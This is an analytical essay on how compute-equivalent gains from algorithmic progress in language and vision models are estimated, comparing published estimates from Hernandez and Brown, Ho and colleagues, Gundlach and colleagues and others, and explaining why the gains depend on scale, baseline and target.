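Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, make the point with an analogy from computer science. An algorithm whose running time grows in proportion to n can be slower than one that grows as n² if it has a large fixed overhead for each item. Suppose the first takes 1,000 × n steps and the second takes n². For 100 items, the first needs 100,000 steps and the second needs 10,000. They are equal at 1,000 items, and at a million items the first is a thousand times faster. If nobody could process more than a few hundred items, the n² algorithm would be the sensible choice.

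Something like this seems to happen in machine learning. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an experiment by Andrej Karpathy, who gave a miniature Transformer for images the same compute as a network from 1989 and found that it performed poorly. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) sorts improvements to language models into those that depend on compute and those that don't. The compute-dependent improvements had no effect or slightly reduced performance in its tests on a small model, while the others helped at every scale. A researcher with a small budget could therefore easily discard a method that works well at a larger scale, though tests on a small model can't show where the curves cross.

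A change that helps at small scale can also hurt at large scale. A paper cited by Forethought found that filtering low-quality text out of the training data helps when compute is small, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. Multiplying a large run's compute by the gain measured in a small experiment would then count a harmful change as an improvement.

Some gains don't follow a power law. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from switching from Kaplan's split of compute between model size and data to Hoffmann's, assuming Hoffmann's loss formula is correct. Their equation gives a gain of about 1.5 at 10^17 FLOP, almost exactly 1 near 10^19, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 and about 7 at 10^23. The curves for the two splits touch without crossing, because Hoffmann's split is by construction the best one under that formula. An experiment at 10^19 FLOP would have shown no benefit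 from a change that was worth several times the compute a few years later.

A developer who knows both methods can always choose the better one, so learning a new method never reduces what they can do. But if "2020 algorithms" means whichever 2020 method works best at each budget, the reference curve follows one method up to the budget where another overtakes it, then follows the other. A later algorithm gives a fixed gain only if it improves on each of those methods by the same factor.

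### Unequal floors

The old method can still match the new one with enough compute if their exponents differ, but it may never do so if their loss floors differ. Suppose the old method has a loss floor of 2.0 and the new one 1.9, while both have a = 86.2 and α = 0.093. The new method's loss is then 0.1 lower at every budget. The table gives its gain by the extra-compute definition.

| Compute with the new method (FLOP) | Loss | Gain over the old method |
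|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 4.70 | 1.5 |
| 10^20 | 3.09 | 2.6 |
| 10^24 | 2.41 | 11 |
| 10^28 | 2.11 | 850 |
| 10^31 | 2.01 | 14 billion |
| 10^32 | 1.99 | No finite value |

A researcher who tested both methods up to 10^20 FLOP would see a modest gain that rises slowly, and would have no reason to expect it to go to infinity at around 4 × 10^31 FLOP, where the new method's loss reaches 2.0. Past that point, "equivalent compute" has no meaning, because no amount of compute would let the old method match the new one.

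Defining the gain as the compute saved in matching the old method's results can hide this. The new method can match any of those results with a smaller, finite budget, so the saving always has a value, but it never covers results that only the new method can reach. Extending the old method's curve with a straight line also hides the problem, because a line that slopes downwards eventually reaches any loss.

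Whether methods have different loss floors depends on what sets the floor. If it is only the unpredictability of the text, the floor should be the same for every method, as Gundlach and colleagues assume. When they fitted it separately for their LSTM and two kinds of Transformer, they got values close to 1.9 for all three. But their models were small and their losses were far above the floor, so this is weak evidence about what would happen near it. A method can also add its own limit. For example, a model that sees only the last ten words can't use a name from the previous page, however large it is or however long it trains.

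A less extreme version of the problem arises when extra compute barely helps the old method. Davidson and colleagues warn that a high gain may mean the baseline is bad at using compute, not that the new technique is very good. For one combination of techniques, a simple extrapolation gave a gain of 1,200,000 on a hard maths benchmark and 6 on an easier one. They thought some of these estimates were implausibly high and suspected the extrapolation was at fault.

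### Cheaper chips and cheaper answers

People often confuse the gain from a better algorithm with the gain from cheaper hardware, because both let a developer do more with the same money. Davidson's framework separates them:

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

If software improves fivefold, the price per FLOP halves and the budget grows tenfold, effective compute grows a hundredfold, but only the fivefold software improvement is a compute-equivalent gain. Cheaper chips and bigger budgets move a developer further along the same compute-performance curve, while a better algorithm changes the curve. A chip that halves the price of a FLOP does so for every algorithm that runs equally well on it, so measuring that gain doesn't require checking whether two curves are parallel.

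Training prices alone don't measure algorithmic progress. Hernandez and Brown cite a competition in which the cost of training an image classifier to a set accuracy fell 184-fold, from $2,323 to $12.60. They found only a tenfold reduction in the FLOP needed for the same accuracy, although over a different period. The fall in price combined better algorithms with better chips, cheaper cloud computing and fuller use of each chip's capacity.

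Counting FLOP misses some improvements that developers would want. FlashAttention, a faster way for chips to carry out the attention operation, reduces training time and energy use but doesn't change the number of FLOP, so its compute-equivalent gain is 1.

The gain also leaves out the compute needed to run the finished model. The small model with the verifier needed less than a twenty-sixth of the larger model's training compute. Generating and rating 100 solutions took about 200 times as much compute per answer as a single attempt by the small model. The larger model has 29 times as many parameters, so the small one used roughly seven times as much compute per answer as the larger one. Davidson and colleagues report the compute used to run the model separately for this reason. For a company that answers millions of questions a day, the small model could easily be more expensive.

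### Multiplying successive gains

Forecasts usually multiply gains together. If a second method is worth ten times the compute of the first, and a third is worth four times the compute of the second, the third should be worth forty times the compute of the first. By definition, this is correct as long as both gains refer to the same level of performance. In symbols:

f₁₃(C) = f₁₂(C) × f₂₃(C / f₁₂(C))

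The first method with compute C performs as well as the second with compute C/f₁₂(C), so the third method's gain over the second should be measured at C/f₁₂(C).

Multiplying gains measured at different scales works only if the gains don't depend on scale, but researchers tend to measure each gain at whatever scale is common at the time. Suppose the second method's gain over the first is 10 at 10^18 FLOP and 100 at 10^23, as in the earlier table, and the third method's gain over the second is always 4. The combined gain is then 40 at the smaller scale and 400 at the larger one. Someone who measured the first gain at the smaller scale and the second at the larger would get 40, which underestimates the combined gain at the larger scale by a factor of ten.

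When researchers combine the gains from improvements they tested separately, they also assume that the gains multiply. If one change to a baseline has a gain of 2 and another has a gain of 3, together they have a gain of 6 only if the second works just as well once the first is in place. If both changes fix the same weakness, the combined gain could be much smaller. Davidson and colleagues expected this for techniques aimed at the same task, and Hernandez and Brown warned that gains might combine in ways that are hard to predict. Gundlach and colleagues later measured a shortfall.

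Multiplying the gain by the growth in physical compute is accurate only if the gain stays the same at the larger budget. In the example with exponents of 0.08 and 0.10, the new method has a gain of 10 at 10^17 FLOP. If the developer's budget then grows a thousandfold, to 10^20 FLOP, a fixed multiplier gives 10^21 FLOP of effective compute, but the curves give about 5.6 × 10^21. For an improvement that fades with scale, as data filtering may do, a fixed multiplier would overestimate effective compute.

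## Estimates of how much compute better algorithms have saved

Published estimates of the gain from better algorithms range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year. Almost all of them either measure the gain at one level of performance or assume that it is the same at every level. A forecaster can therefore use them to judge roughly how fast progress has been, but not whether a single multiplier is valid.

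### Training newer networks to match AlexNet

To measure the gain, Hernandez and Brown first trained AlexNet on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its five best guesses included the right label for 79.1 per cent of the test photographs. They then trained newer networks, mostly from public code, until each reached the same score, and counted the FLOP this took.

The 44-fold saving that Cotra relied on came from EfficientNet, a 2019 network that made 22 times fewer passes through the photographs than AlexNet and used half as much compute per pass. GoogLeNet, from 2014, used more than twice as much compute per pass as AlexNet, but needed so few passes that it still used 4.3 times less compute overall.

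This method makes no assumption about the shape of any curve, so it is the most trustworthy of the estimates for what it measures, but small choices still affected the result. AlexNet had reached 99.6 per cent of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. If its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. Hernandez and Brown also made the newer networks' training adjustments shrink more smoothly, which often raised the measured gain two- to fourfold but barely changed the networks' final accuracy.

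The rate also varied between tasks. In machine translation, a Transformer matched a system from three years earlier with 61 times less compute, which means the compute needed halved every six months instead of every 16.

Hernandez and Brown then multiplied the 25-fold gain in algorithms' efficiency at reaching AlexNet's accuracy by the 300,000-fold growth in the physical compute used by the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018. This gave a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. The calculation assumes a constant multiplier, because it applies a gain measured on runs of at most about 5 × 10^17 FLOP to runs hundreds of thousands of times larger. They described this part of their paper as more speculative than the rest.

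They thought 25 was probably too low. Their method measures progress only after somebody has demonstrated a capability, so it leaves out whatever made the capability possible. They guessed that DQN, an early game-playing program, could easily have needed 1,000 times more compute than AlphaGo to play Go as well. For still older methods, the comparison might give "an astronomical number that might not have much meaning", and they recommended looking at the whole compute-performance curve instead.

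### Fitting one formula to many systems

Few people could afford to retrain the largest models. The alternative is to fit a formula to published results and credit algorithms with whatever improvement the growth in compute doesn't explain. The accuracy of this estimate depends on the formula. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* compares the method to the Solow residual, which economists use to estimate technological progress from the economic growth that extra labour and capital don't explain.

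Erdil and Besiroglu used this approach on published ImageNet classifiers. They modelled accuracy with one S-shaped term for compute and another for data. The compute term depends on this sum:

0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

One year of progress therefore has the same effect as multiplying compute by e^(0.159/0.154), or about 2.8. By repeatedly resampling the data, they estimated that the compute required halves every nine months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. The formula adds the year to the logarithm of compute, so a year of progress is equivalent to the same multiple of compute for small and large projects. They assumed a constant rate of progress because they had too few models to fit anything more flexible, and they warned against concluding that the real pace had been constant.

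Ho and colleagues did the same for language. They gathered more than 400 models from about 200 papers and their own tests, of which 231 had enough information to use. All had been tested on one of three standard collections of text. The formula was Hoffmann's loss formula, with better algorithms acting as if they enlarged the model and its data. Without the loss floor, which their preferred version omits, it is:

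loss = A/(N × e^(g × t))^p + B/(D × e^(h × t))^q

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, g is the yearly growth in the effectiveness of parameters and h is the yearly growth in the effectiveness of data. Since training compute is proportional to N × D, effective compute grows at the rate g + h.

The constants A and B could differ between the three collections of text, but g, h, p and q had to be the same for every system. A recurrent network from 2012 and a Transformer from 2023 therefore have the same scaling exponents in this formula, and the gain between them depends only on their dates. Unlike the versions with changing exponents, this one could not have shown a gain that grows with compute.

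This version produced Ho and colleagues' halving time, which was more precisely 8.4 months, with an interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Using a slightly faster rate pooled from the ten best-fitting versions, they calculated by simple extrapolation that algorithmic progress between 2014 and 2023 was worth about 22,000 times as much compute. A halving time of 8.4 months would give about 7,400 times over the same nine years.

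No two models in Ho and colleagues' data show a 22,000-fold gain, or even a 10,000-fold one, because nobody in 2014 trained a language model with enough compute to make the comparison. Ho and colleagues called the extrapolation naive and warned that it ignores scale. Gundlach and colleagues later used small experiments to reconstruct a total of similar size, and attributed most of it to two changes whose gains grow with compute.

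Compute also grew as algorithms improved, which makes it hard to separate their effects with any formula. When Ho and colleagues refitted the formula without the Transformers, the central estimate was 8.8 months, but the interval ran from −31 to 35 months. That interval is too wide to establish from the older models alone that algorithms improved at all.

This estimate has nevertheless become the standard one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study to support its statement that algorithmic efficiency improves 2- to 6-fold a year, which matches Ho and colleagues' interval. A survey by Anson Ho for Epoch AI's newsletter now gives a wider interval for the same work, 1.5- to 64-fold a year, after an update to the data.

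### Easy and hard targets

If the old and new curves were parallel, it wouldn't matter which level of performance researchers chose as the target. Erdil and Besiroglu checked this by estimating how quickly the compute needed for different ImageNet accuracies had fallen. Accuracy here is the share of images for which the network's first guess is right, which is about 63 per cent for AlexNet. The last column converts their halving times into yearly gains.

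| Target accuracy | Halving time (months) | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 7.46 | 3.0 |
| 80% | 6.71 | 3.5 |
| 84% | 5.35 | 4.7 |
| 88% | 0.67 | about 250,000 |

An early method can reach an easy target with a bit more compute, so later methods save little. The early method may need an enormous amount of compute to reach a hard target, or may never reach it, so better algorithms get credit for nearly all of the improvement.

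The gain barely changes until the target approaches the best results of the time. This agrees with what Hernandez and Brown found. They expected the rate to depend heavily on the target, and were surprised that the compute needed to match the accuracy of ResNet-50, a much better network than AlexNet, halved every 17 months. One multiplier seems to work fairly well for targets that old methods could reach comfortably, but transformative AI is not such a target.

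An easy target can also hide an improvement entirely. VGG-11, a 2014 network, ended up more accurate than AlexNet but needed more compute to reach any accuracy AlexNet could reach, so it counts as a step backwards at AlexNet's level.

The figure of 250,000 isn't good evidence that the curves diverge, because so few models reach 88 per cent and they appeared close together. Ho's survey for Epoch AI gives a more recent example of this problem. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that happened every month, the yearly gain would be a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million.

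Averaging over many targets reduces the problem but requires choosing weights. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds the model that reached each of several scores on a capabilities index with the least compute. It fits a separate trend for each score and takes a weighted mean, which gives an efficiency gain of about 60-fold a year. Ho's survey lists the same work with a median of 16-fold. The estimate measures catch-up progress, meaning how quickly others can repeat with less compute what the leaders have already done.

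### Developers who choose their own budgets

Whitfill (2025) raised a different objection to Ho and colleagues' method in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. Their formula treats all developers in a given year as having equally good algorithms, which is clearly false. Developers also know something about how good their own algorithms are when they decide how much data and compute to use.

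If developers with better algorithms also tend to use more data, the fit will attribute to data improvements that came from algorithms, and so underestimate algorithmic progress. The fit could also overestimate it. A company with better algorithms may not bother to collect an enormous dataset, and if good algorithms therefore go with less data, data will look less useful than it is.

Whitfill thought there was some evidence that Ho and colleagues had overestimated the rate of progress. Their fit gave a data exponent of about 0.04, compared with about 0.37 in experiments that kept the algorithm fixed. The estimated rate is the yearly improvement divided by this exponent, so an exponent nine times too small would make the rate nine times too high.

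The correction applies to the growth rate, so its effect compounds each year. If the compute needed halves every 8.4 months, efficiency grows 2.7-fold a year. At a ninth of that growth rate, it would grow 12 per cent a year, and the total gain over nine years would fall from about 7,400-fold to 2.7-fold. In his survey, Ho called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

But one comparison is probably not enough to support a factor of nine. Whitfill describes it as a first-pass estimate and notes that the exponents could differ for many other reasons. Hoffmann and colleagues' published value was 0.28, which would make the factor seven. Ho and colleagues also left out the loss floor. Omitting it tends to lower a fitted exponent, but they found that including it made little difference to the halving time. The exponent could therefore be far too low without the estimated rate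 of progress being wrong by the same factor.

Whitfill's simulations produced smaller errors. They combined the real dataset sizes and dates with invented differences in algorithmic quality, and set true progress at 45 per cent a year. The fitted estimate was 93 per cent when better algorithms tended to be used with less data (a correlation of −0.5) and 16.5 per cent when they tended to be used with more (a correlation of 0.5). The exact numbers depend on how much developers differ, but even the direction of the error is uncertain. Experiments avoid this problem because the researchers decide how much compute each method gets.

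### One slope for every model

Older benchmarks quickly become too easy for new models, which makes it difficult to compare models over long periods. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale. Each model has a number for its capability and each benchmark has one for its difficulty, and a model's expected score on a benchmark depends on the difference between them. Two models can then be compared even if they were never run on the same benchmark, provided that one number fairly summarizes what a model can do.

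They related capability to training compute F with a straight line:

capability = k × ln(F) + b

The slope k is how much capability rises with compute, and the offset b represents the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, each with four models of different sizes. The models within a generation share a training recipe, so differences in algorithms should not distort the slope. This avoids much of the problem that Whitfill identified.

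The average slope was 0.168. Using that slope for every model, they found that b rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. The yearly gain is therefore:

e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

The result is very sensitive to the slope, k. The slopes for Llama and Llama 2 give gains of 5-fold and 4-fold a year, while the lower slope for Llama 3.1 gives 20-fold. With a lower slope, capability rises less for a given increase in compute, so the same rise in capability is equivalent to a larger increase in compute. Including all the uncertainty, the range is 1- to 50-fold.

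Fixing k makes the lines parallel, which is the same as assuming a constant multiplier. Ho, Denain and colleagues acknowledge that progress could change the slope and that they didn't have enough data to test this. The low slope for Llama 3.1 may be a hint that it does, although they could not explain the difference and each slope comes from only four models.

### Shared progress and "secret sauce"

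If developers' algorithms differ as much as Whitfill suspected, a yearly average leaves out large differences between companies. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) separated the progress that all developers share from the advantages of particular companies. They used the scores of 809 models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. They converted each score to log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, and modelled it as a function of training compute, release period and developer.

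A tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds by 0.789. With the same compute and type of developer, models from the last period had log-odds 0.692 higher than models from the first. The shared gain over roughly a year and a half was therefore equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(0.692/0.789), or about 7.5.

The differences between developers were much larger. Microsoft's models were as good as those a typical small developer would make with 61 times as much compute, while DeepSeek's advantage was only 2.3-fold. Even within one company, the models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times more efficiently than those at the 10th. A single figure for the algorithms of 2024 therefore averages over differences larger than several years of measured progress.

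The 7.5-fold gain assumes the same slope for every model, which the paper's other regressions give reason to doubt. Mertens and colleagues split 122 models from major developers into a smaller and a larger half by training compute. Log-odds rose by 1.10 per tenfold increase in compute in the smaller half and by 0.47 in the larger half. Dividing the period effects by those slopes gives a shared gain of 1.7-fold for the smaller models and about 51-fold for the larger ones. The effect for the smaller models isn't statistically distinguishable from zero, and each half has only 61 models. Still, the results are consistent with gains that grow with scale, and also with a curve that flattens at high scores.

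The estimated saving also depends on the choice of target. The compute needed to reach a score of 15 per cent, after correcting for guessing, fell 50-fold among major developers and nearly 8,000-fold when Mertens and colleagues included small ones. The 50-fold fall is the difference in compute between Google's Flan UL2 and Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a larger model and retraining it, so the compute figure for Minitron leaves out most of the compute used to produce it.

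Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, can make progress look faster in the same way. Ho's survey gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of BERT's performance with 3 per cent of its training compute. This saves compute for someone who wants a smaller copy of an existing model, but it doesn't help a developer build something better than the best existing model, because there is no better model to copy. A forecaster who multiplied the compute of the largest future runs by this gain would count a saving that those runs can't use.

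At the frontier, compute mattered far more. The training compute of the best-scoring model grew by a factor of nearly 5,000 over the period, and Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 per cent of frontier performance to scale. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, which covered about 7,000 models or versions of models from 2022 to 2026. They estimated the best score that developers could expect from a given amount of pre-training compute. On four of six tasks, estimates fitted to earlier models also described later ones well, while in mathematical reasoning the best expected score for the same compute kept rising. If algorithms had increased effective compute several-fold each year on all six tasks, the best expected score should have risen on all six, unless scores were already close to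 the maximum.

### Better data or better models

The observational studies can't show whether developers found better methods or better text. Beren (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argued that most of the progress came from better text, although he thought architectures and optimisers had recently begun to contribute more. Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by combining model recipes and public text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an openly documented model. The collections ranged from OpenWebText, which contains pages recommended by Reddit users, to UltraFineWeb, a much larger collection of text selected as useful by a trained classifier.

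They trained the combinations from scratch with budgets between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, switching from the oldest data to the newest was equivalent to using 12 times as much compute, while switching from the oldest model recipe to the newest was equivalent to using 3.7 times as much.

Multiplying those figures gives a combined gain of 44-fold. But Patel and Han found a gain of only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, when they compared the 2019 recipe and data directly with those of 2025. They describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent because the sum of a model effect and a data effect explained 88 per cent of the variation in benchmark scores. But compute-equivalent gains don't necessarily multiply when effects on scores roughly add, and here the product is about three times the gain measured directly.

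Their estimate of 1.57-fold a year is well below Ho and colleagues', and Patel and Han suggest that their models were too small to show many of the gains. They expect better data to matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from messy text. Many model improvements keep training stable as models and computer clusters grow, so they may save nothing in a small experiment, but a large run without them might fail. The finding that better data matters three times as much as better models therefore applies to 10^19 FLOP, and could be different or even reversed for the largest runs.

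Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* also reports a low figure, about 1.6-fold a year with data and model size held fixed. This excludes gains from better data and from better ways of dividing compute between data and parameters, so it is unsurprising that the result is lower than most observational estimates.

### Speed records and falling prices

Some evidence for fast progress comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set loss as quickly as possible. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found a 31-fold speedup between May 2024 and March 2026, or about 6.5-fold a year. It attributed a factor of 6.7 to ideas taken from elsewhere, 3.0 to adapted ideas and only 1.6 to new inventions. Most of the speedup came from bringing an outdated starting point up to date, so it is weak evidence of how fast the best methods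 improved.

Other estimates start from the price of using models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year for leading models. After restricting the data to open models and dividing out the fall in hardware prices, it attributed about 3-fold a year to better algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a figure of 3.22 for this kind of estimate, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.54 to 6.75, and treats it as agreeing with Ho and colleagues' training estimate because the two are close. But developers can use more compute in training to reduce the compute needed to run a model. One estimate cited in that paper is that cutting inference compute tenfold takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. A fall in the price of using models is therefore weak evidence that training them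 takes less compute.

Ho's own best guess in the Epoch AI survey is about 10-fold a year, including training after the main phase, with an 80 per cent range of 2- to 50-fold. He was uneasy that this implies a roughly million-fold gain between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which are almost six years apart but not very different in design. He suspects that better data and gains that grow with scale explain much of the total.

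The yearly figures below are central estimates, converted where necessary from halving times or totals.

| Estimate | Gain per year | What it holds constant |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, images | 1.7 | The target, AlexNet's accuracy |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, images | 2.5 | The value of a year's progress at every amount of compute |
| Ho and colleagues, language | 2.7 | The scaling exponents of all architectures and years |
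| Ho, Denain and colleagues, many benchmarks | 6 | The slope of capability against compute |
| MIRI, capability index | 60 | The target, for each of several scores |
| Mertens and colleagues, shared progress only | about 3.5 | The slope of log-odds against compute |
| Patel and Han, recipe and data together | 1.57 | The scale of the comparison, about 10^19 FLOP |

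## Evidence that the gain depends on scale and on the baseline

Patel and Han measured a roughly 15-fold gain over six years in small models, while Ho and colleagues' formula implies a 22,000-fold gain over nine years. Both could be roughly right if better algorithms save more compute in larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training old and new kinds of language model at a range of sizes. In the November 2026 version of their paper, they conclude that most of the improvements they tested gave small gains that were about the same at every scale, while two gave large gains that grew with a developer's compute.

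### Improvements that don't multiply

Gundlach and colleagues ran ablation experiments on a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, putting back one older component at a time and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3. At that loss, a model typically gives the right token a probability of about 1 in 200. They chose this easy target because it was the lowest loss that every altered model could reach.

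| Newer component | Older component | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the network's internal numbers before each layer | Rescaling them after each layer | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimiser | Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of each token's position | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler way of rescaling | LayerNorm | 1.09 |
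| Newer schedules for shrinking adjustments | The 2017 schedule | Under 1.05 |

They then reverted the rescaling, position encoding, activation function and schedule together, which gave a "Retro Transformer" close to the original 2017 design. Multiplying the separate gains gives a prediction that the modern Transformer should be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but they measured only 1.33 times. For the whole change from an LSTM to the modern Transformer, the gain predicted by multiplication was 21.7 times and the measured gain was 7.9 times.

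They explain this by analogy with putting a Ford Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run much worse than the Model T did, because the rest of it was designed around a different engine. Someone who swapped out one part at a time would then overestimate how much each part had contributed.

The size of the shortfall is uncertain. The figure of 1.33 comes from curves fitted to many models, but the individual training runs give 2.7, which is much closer to the prediction. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson and colleagues combined layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention in a model of about 50 million parameters. The product of the separate gains was 3.65, and the measured combined gain was 3.48. In a model about twice as large, the product was 1.92 and the measured gain was 1.80. Since the gains from some improvements multiply almost fully, a forecaster can't apply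 a standard discount for the shortfall.

### LSTMs and Transformers at different scales

For the scaling runs, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. For each design, they searched for the best learning rate (the size of the adjustments during training) at 11 model sizes, then fitted a curve to set the learning rate for the other sizes.

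The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach a loss of 4.4. Extending both curves to the compute that developers used in 2017, when the Transformer appeared, gives a gain of about 77. With the fitted exponents of 0.067 and 0.093, the gain nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute.

Other estimates for 2017 are similar. Ho and colleagues attributed a 60-fold gain to the Transformer. Sanderson and colleagues put it at 20- to 50-fold, using the translation results in the original Transformer paper. In that paper, a Transformer trained with 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP did at least as well as the best earlier system, which used 7.7 × 10^19, or 23 times as much. A larger Transformer matched an earlier system that used 52 times its compute. Both earlier systems were ensembles, which average the predictions of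 several models. Ensembling takes a lot of compute for the accuracy it adds, so both ratios probably overstate the Transformer's gain.

The Retro Transformer's exponent was 0.089, close enough to 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues treat the changes since 2017 as independent of scale. But if the difference is real, it would raise the gain by about 10 per cent for each order of magnitude of compute, or 1.8-fold over six orders of magnitude. That is small compared with the effect of replacing the LSTM, but similar to the gains in the table above. Transformers trained with SGD and with AdamW also had nearly the same exponent, although the SGD runs were less stable.

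### The split between model size and data

The other large change was the move from Kaplan's rule for dividing compute between model size and data to Hoffmann's, often called Chinchilla scaling. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from this change using Hoffmann's loss formula and ran no new experiments. Converted into a formula for parameters and tokens, Kaplan's rule is:

N = 3.6 × 10^(−6) × C^0.73

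D = 4.6 × 10^4 × C^0.27

The table shows the results of both rules at 10^19 FLOP and at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which the paper takes as typical of notable models in 2023.

| Compute (FLOP) | Rule | Parameters | Tokens | Loss due to model size | Loss due to limited data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | Kaplan | 270 million | 6.2 billion | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 10^19 | Hoffmann | 230 million | 7.3 billion | 0.59 | 0.71 |
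| 1.3 × 10^22 | Kaplan | 50 billion | 43 billion | 0.09 | 0.43 |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | Hoffmann | 5.8 billion | 370 billion | 0.19 | 0.24 |

At 10^19 FLOP, the two rules give nearly the same model. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives a model that is almost nine times too large and trained on far too little text. That model's total removable loss is 0.53 instead of 0.43, and making up the difference takes 3.7 times as much compute.

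The exponents for model size and data in Hoffmann's formula are the same in every row. The gain grows because Kaplan's rule moves further from the best split as compute increases. Under Kaplan's rule, the loss due to limited data falls only as C^(−0.076), whereas under Hoffmann's it falls as C^(−0.154). Limited data therefore eventually accounts for nearly all of the removable loss, and the gain from correcting the split approaches growth at roughly the square root of compute.

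Later researchers traced Kaplan's error mostly to the way he analysed small models. He left out embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers the network can process and make up a large share of a small model. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* also found, using two-layer Transformers, that this omission accounts for a major part of the disagreement. The error is an awkward precedent for extrapolating from small models, which Gundlach and colleagues also do. They acknowledge that nobody knows which rule many developers followed, so the 3.7-fold gain is what the correction could have provided, and some developers may never have needed it.

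### Reconstructing the historical total

To turn gains that depend on compute into progress over time, Gundlach and colleagues assumed that the compute behind notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. At the compute of 2023, the gain over an LSTM has three parts:

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,360

The factor of 352 comes from switching from LSTMs to Transformers scaled by Kaplan's rule, and the factor of 3.7 comes from correcting that rule. The factor of 2.6 covers everything they treat as independent of scale. It is roughly the 1.33-fold gain from components added since 2017 multiplied by a twofold gain they took from the literature for mixture-of-experts models.

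Because the gains multiply, the paper measures their shares of the total on a logarithmic scale. The two scale-dependent changes together give a gain of about 1,300-fold, which on that scale is 88 per cent of the total 3,360-fold gain. The switch from LSTMs accounts for 72 per cent by itself.

Small models have gained far less. At a loss of 5.3, the measured gain was a factor of 7.9. Multiplying this by rough literature estimates for mixture-of-experts, better data and better tokenization gives 76, about 290 times less than Ho and colleagues' estimate of 22,000. The reconstructed total for 2023 is only 6.5 times less than theirs. Most of the apparent conflict between small experiments and historical estimates therefore disappears if the measured curves continue to large scales.

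Gundlach and colleagues report a total gain of 6,930-fold in their abstract for the 2026 ICML conference, while Forethought quotes 21,400-fold for 2017 to 2025 from another version of the paper. The share due to scale-dependent changes has stayed close to 90 per cent across versions.

### Extending the curves by four orders of magnitude

The total of 3,360 depends on extending curves from about 10^18 FLOP to more than 10^22, so a small error in an exponent can change it greatly. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by making the difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents 25 per cent smaller or larger, while holding the losses at 10^16 FLOP at their measured values. The total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold.

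They also tried keeping the constant a fixed, and got a range from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. That range is less informative because fixing a pins the curve at a budget of 1 FLOP, so changing the exponent also changes the predicted losses in the range where the experiments had already measured them. But even the narrower range includes Ho and colleagues' 22,000, so the reconstruction doesn't refute that figure. In all of these tests, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the logarithm.

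A change of 25 per cent is much larger than the statistical error in the fits, which is about 0.001 for the LSTM exponent. According to the paper, tuning and the choice of data are likely to be bigger sources of error. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers well but have published very little on scaling LSTMs. With equally thorough tuning at every size, the LSTM's curve might be steeper.

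The LSTM baseline had a single layer. Gundlach and colleagues also tried two layers and got worse results at every size and a smaller exponent, which is decent evidence that they had not picked a weak design. But they trained the LSTM to learn from only 32 tokens at a time, which may have handicapped it. On the other hand, all the models worked with passages of just 128 tokens, which probably understates the Transformer's advantage. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* notes that Kaplan and colleagues found Transformers scale better than LSTMs because they make use of long contexts.

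Modern versions of the LSTM do much better. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared Transformers with xLSTM, a recurrent design whose cells can process a whole passage in parallel during training. The comparison covered 672 models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters, each trained with up to 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The xLSTM reached a lower loss than the Transformer at every compute budget, over a range of almost five orders of magnitude. It uses less compute to combine information from different tokens in long passages, which leaves more for the rest of the network.

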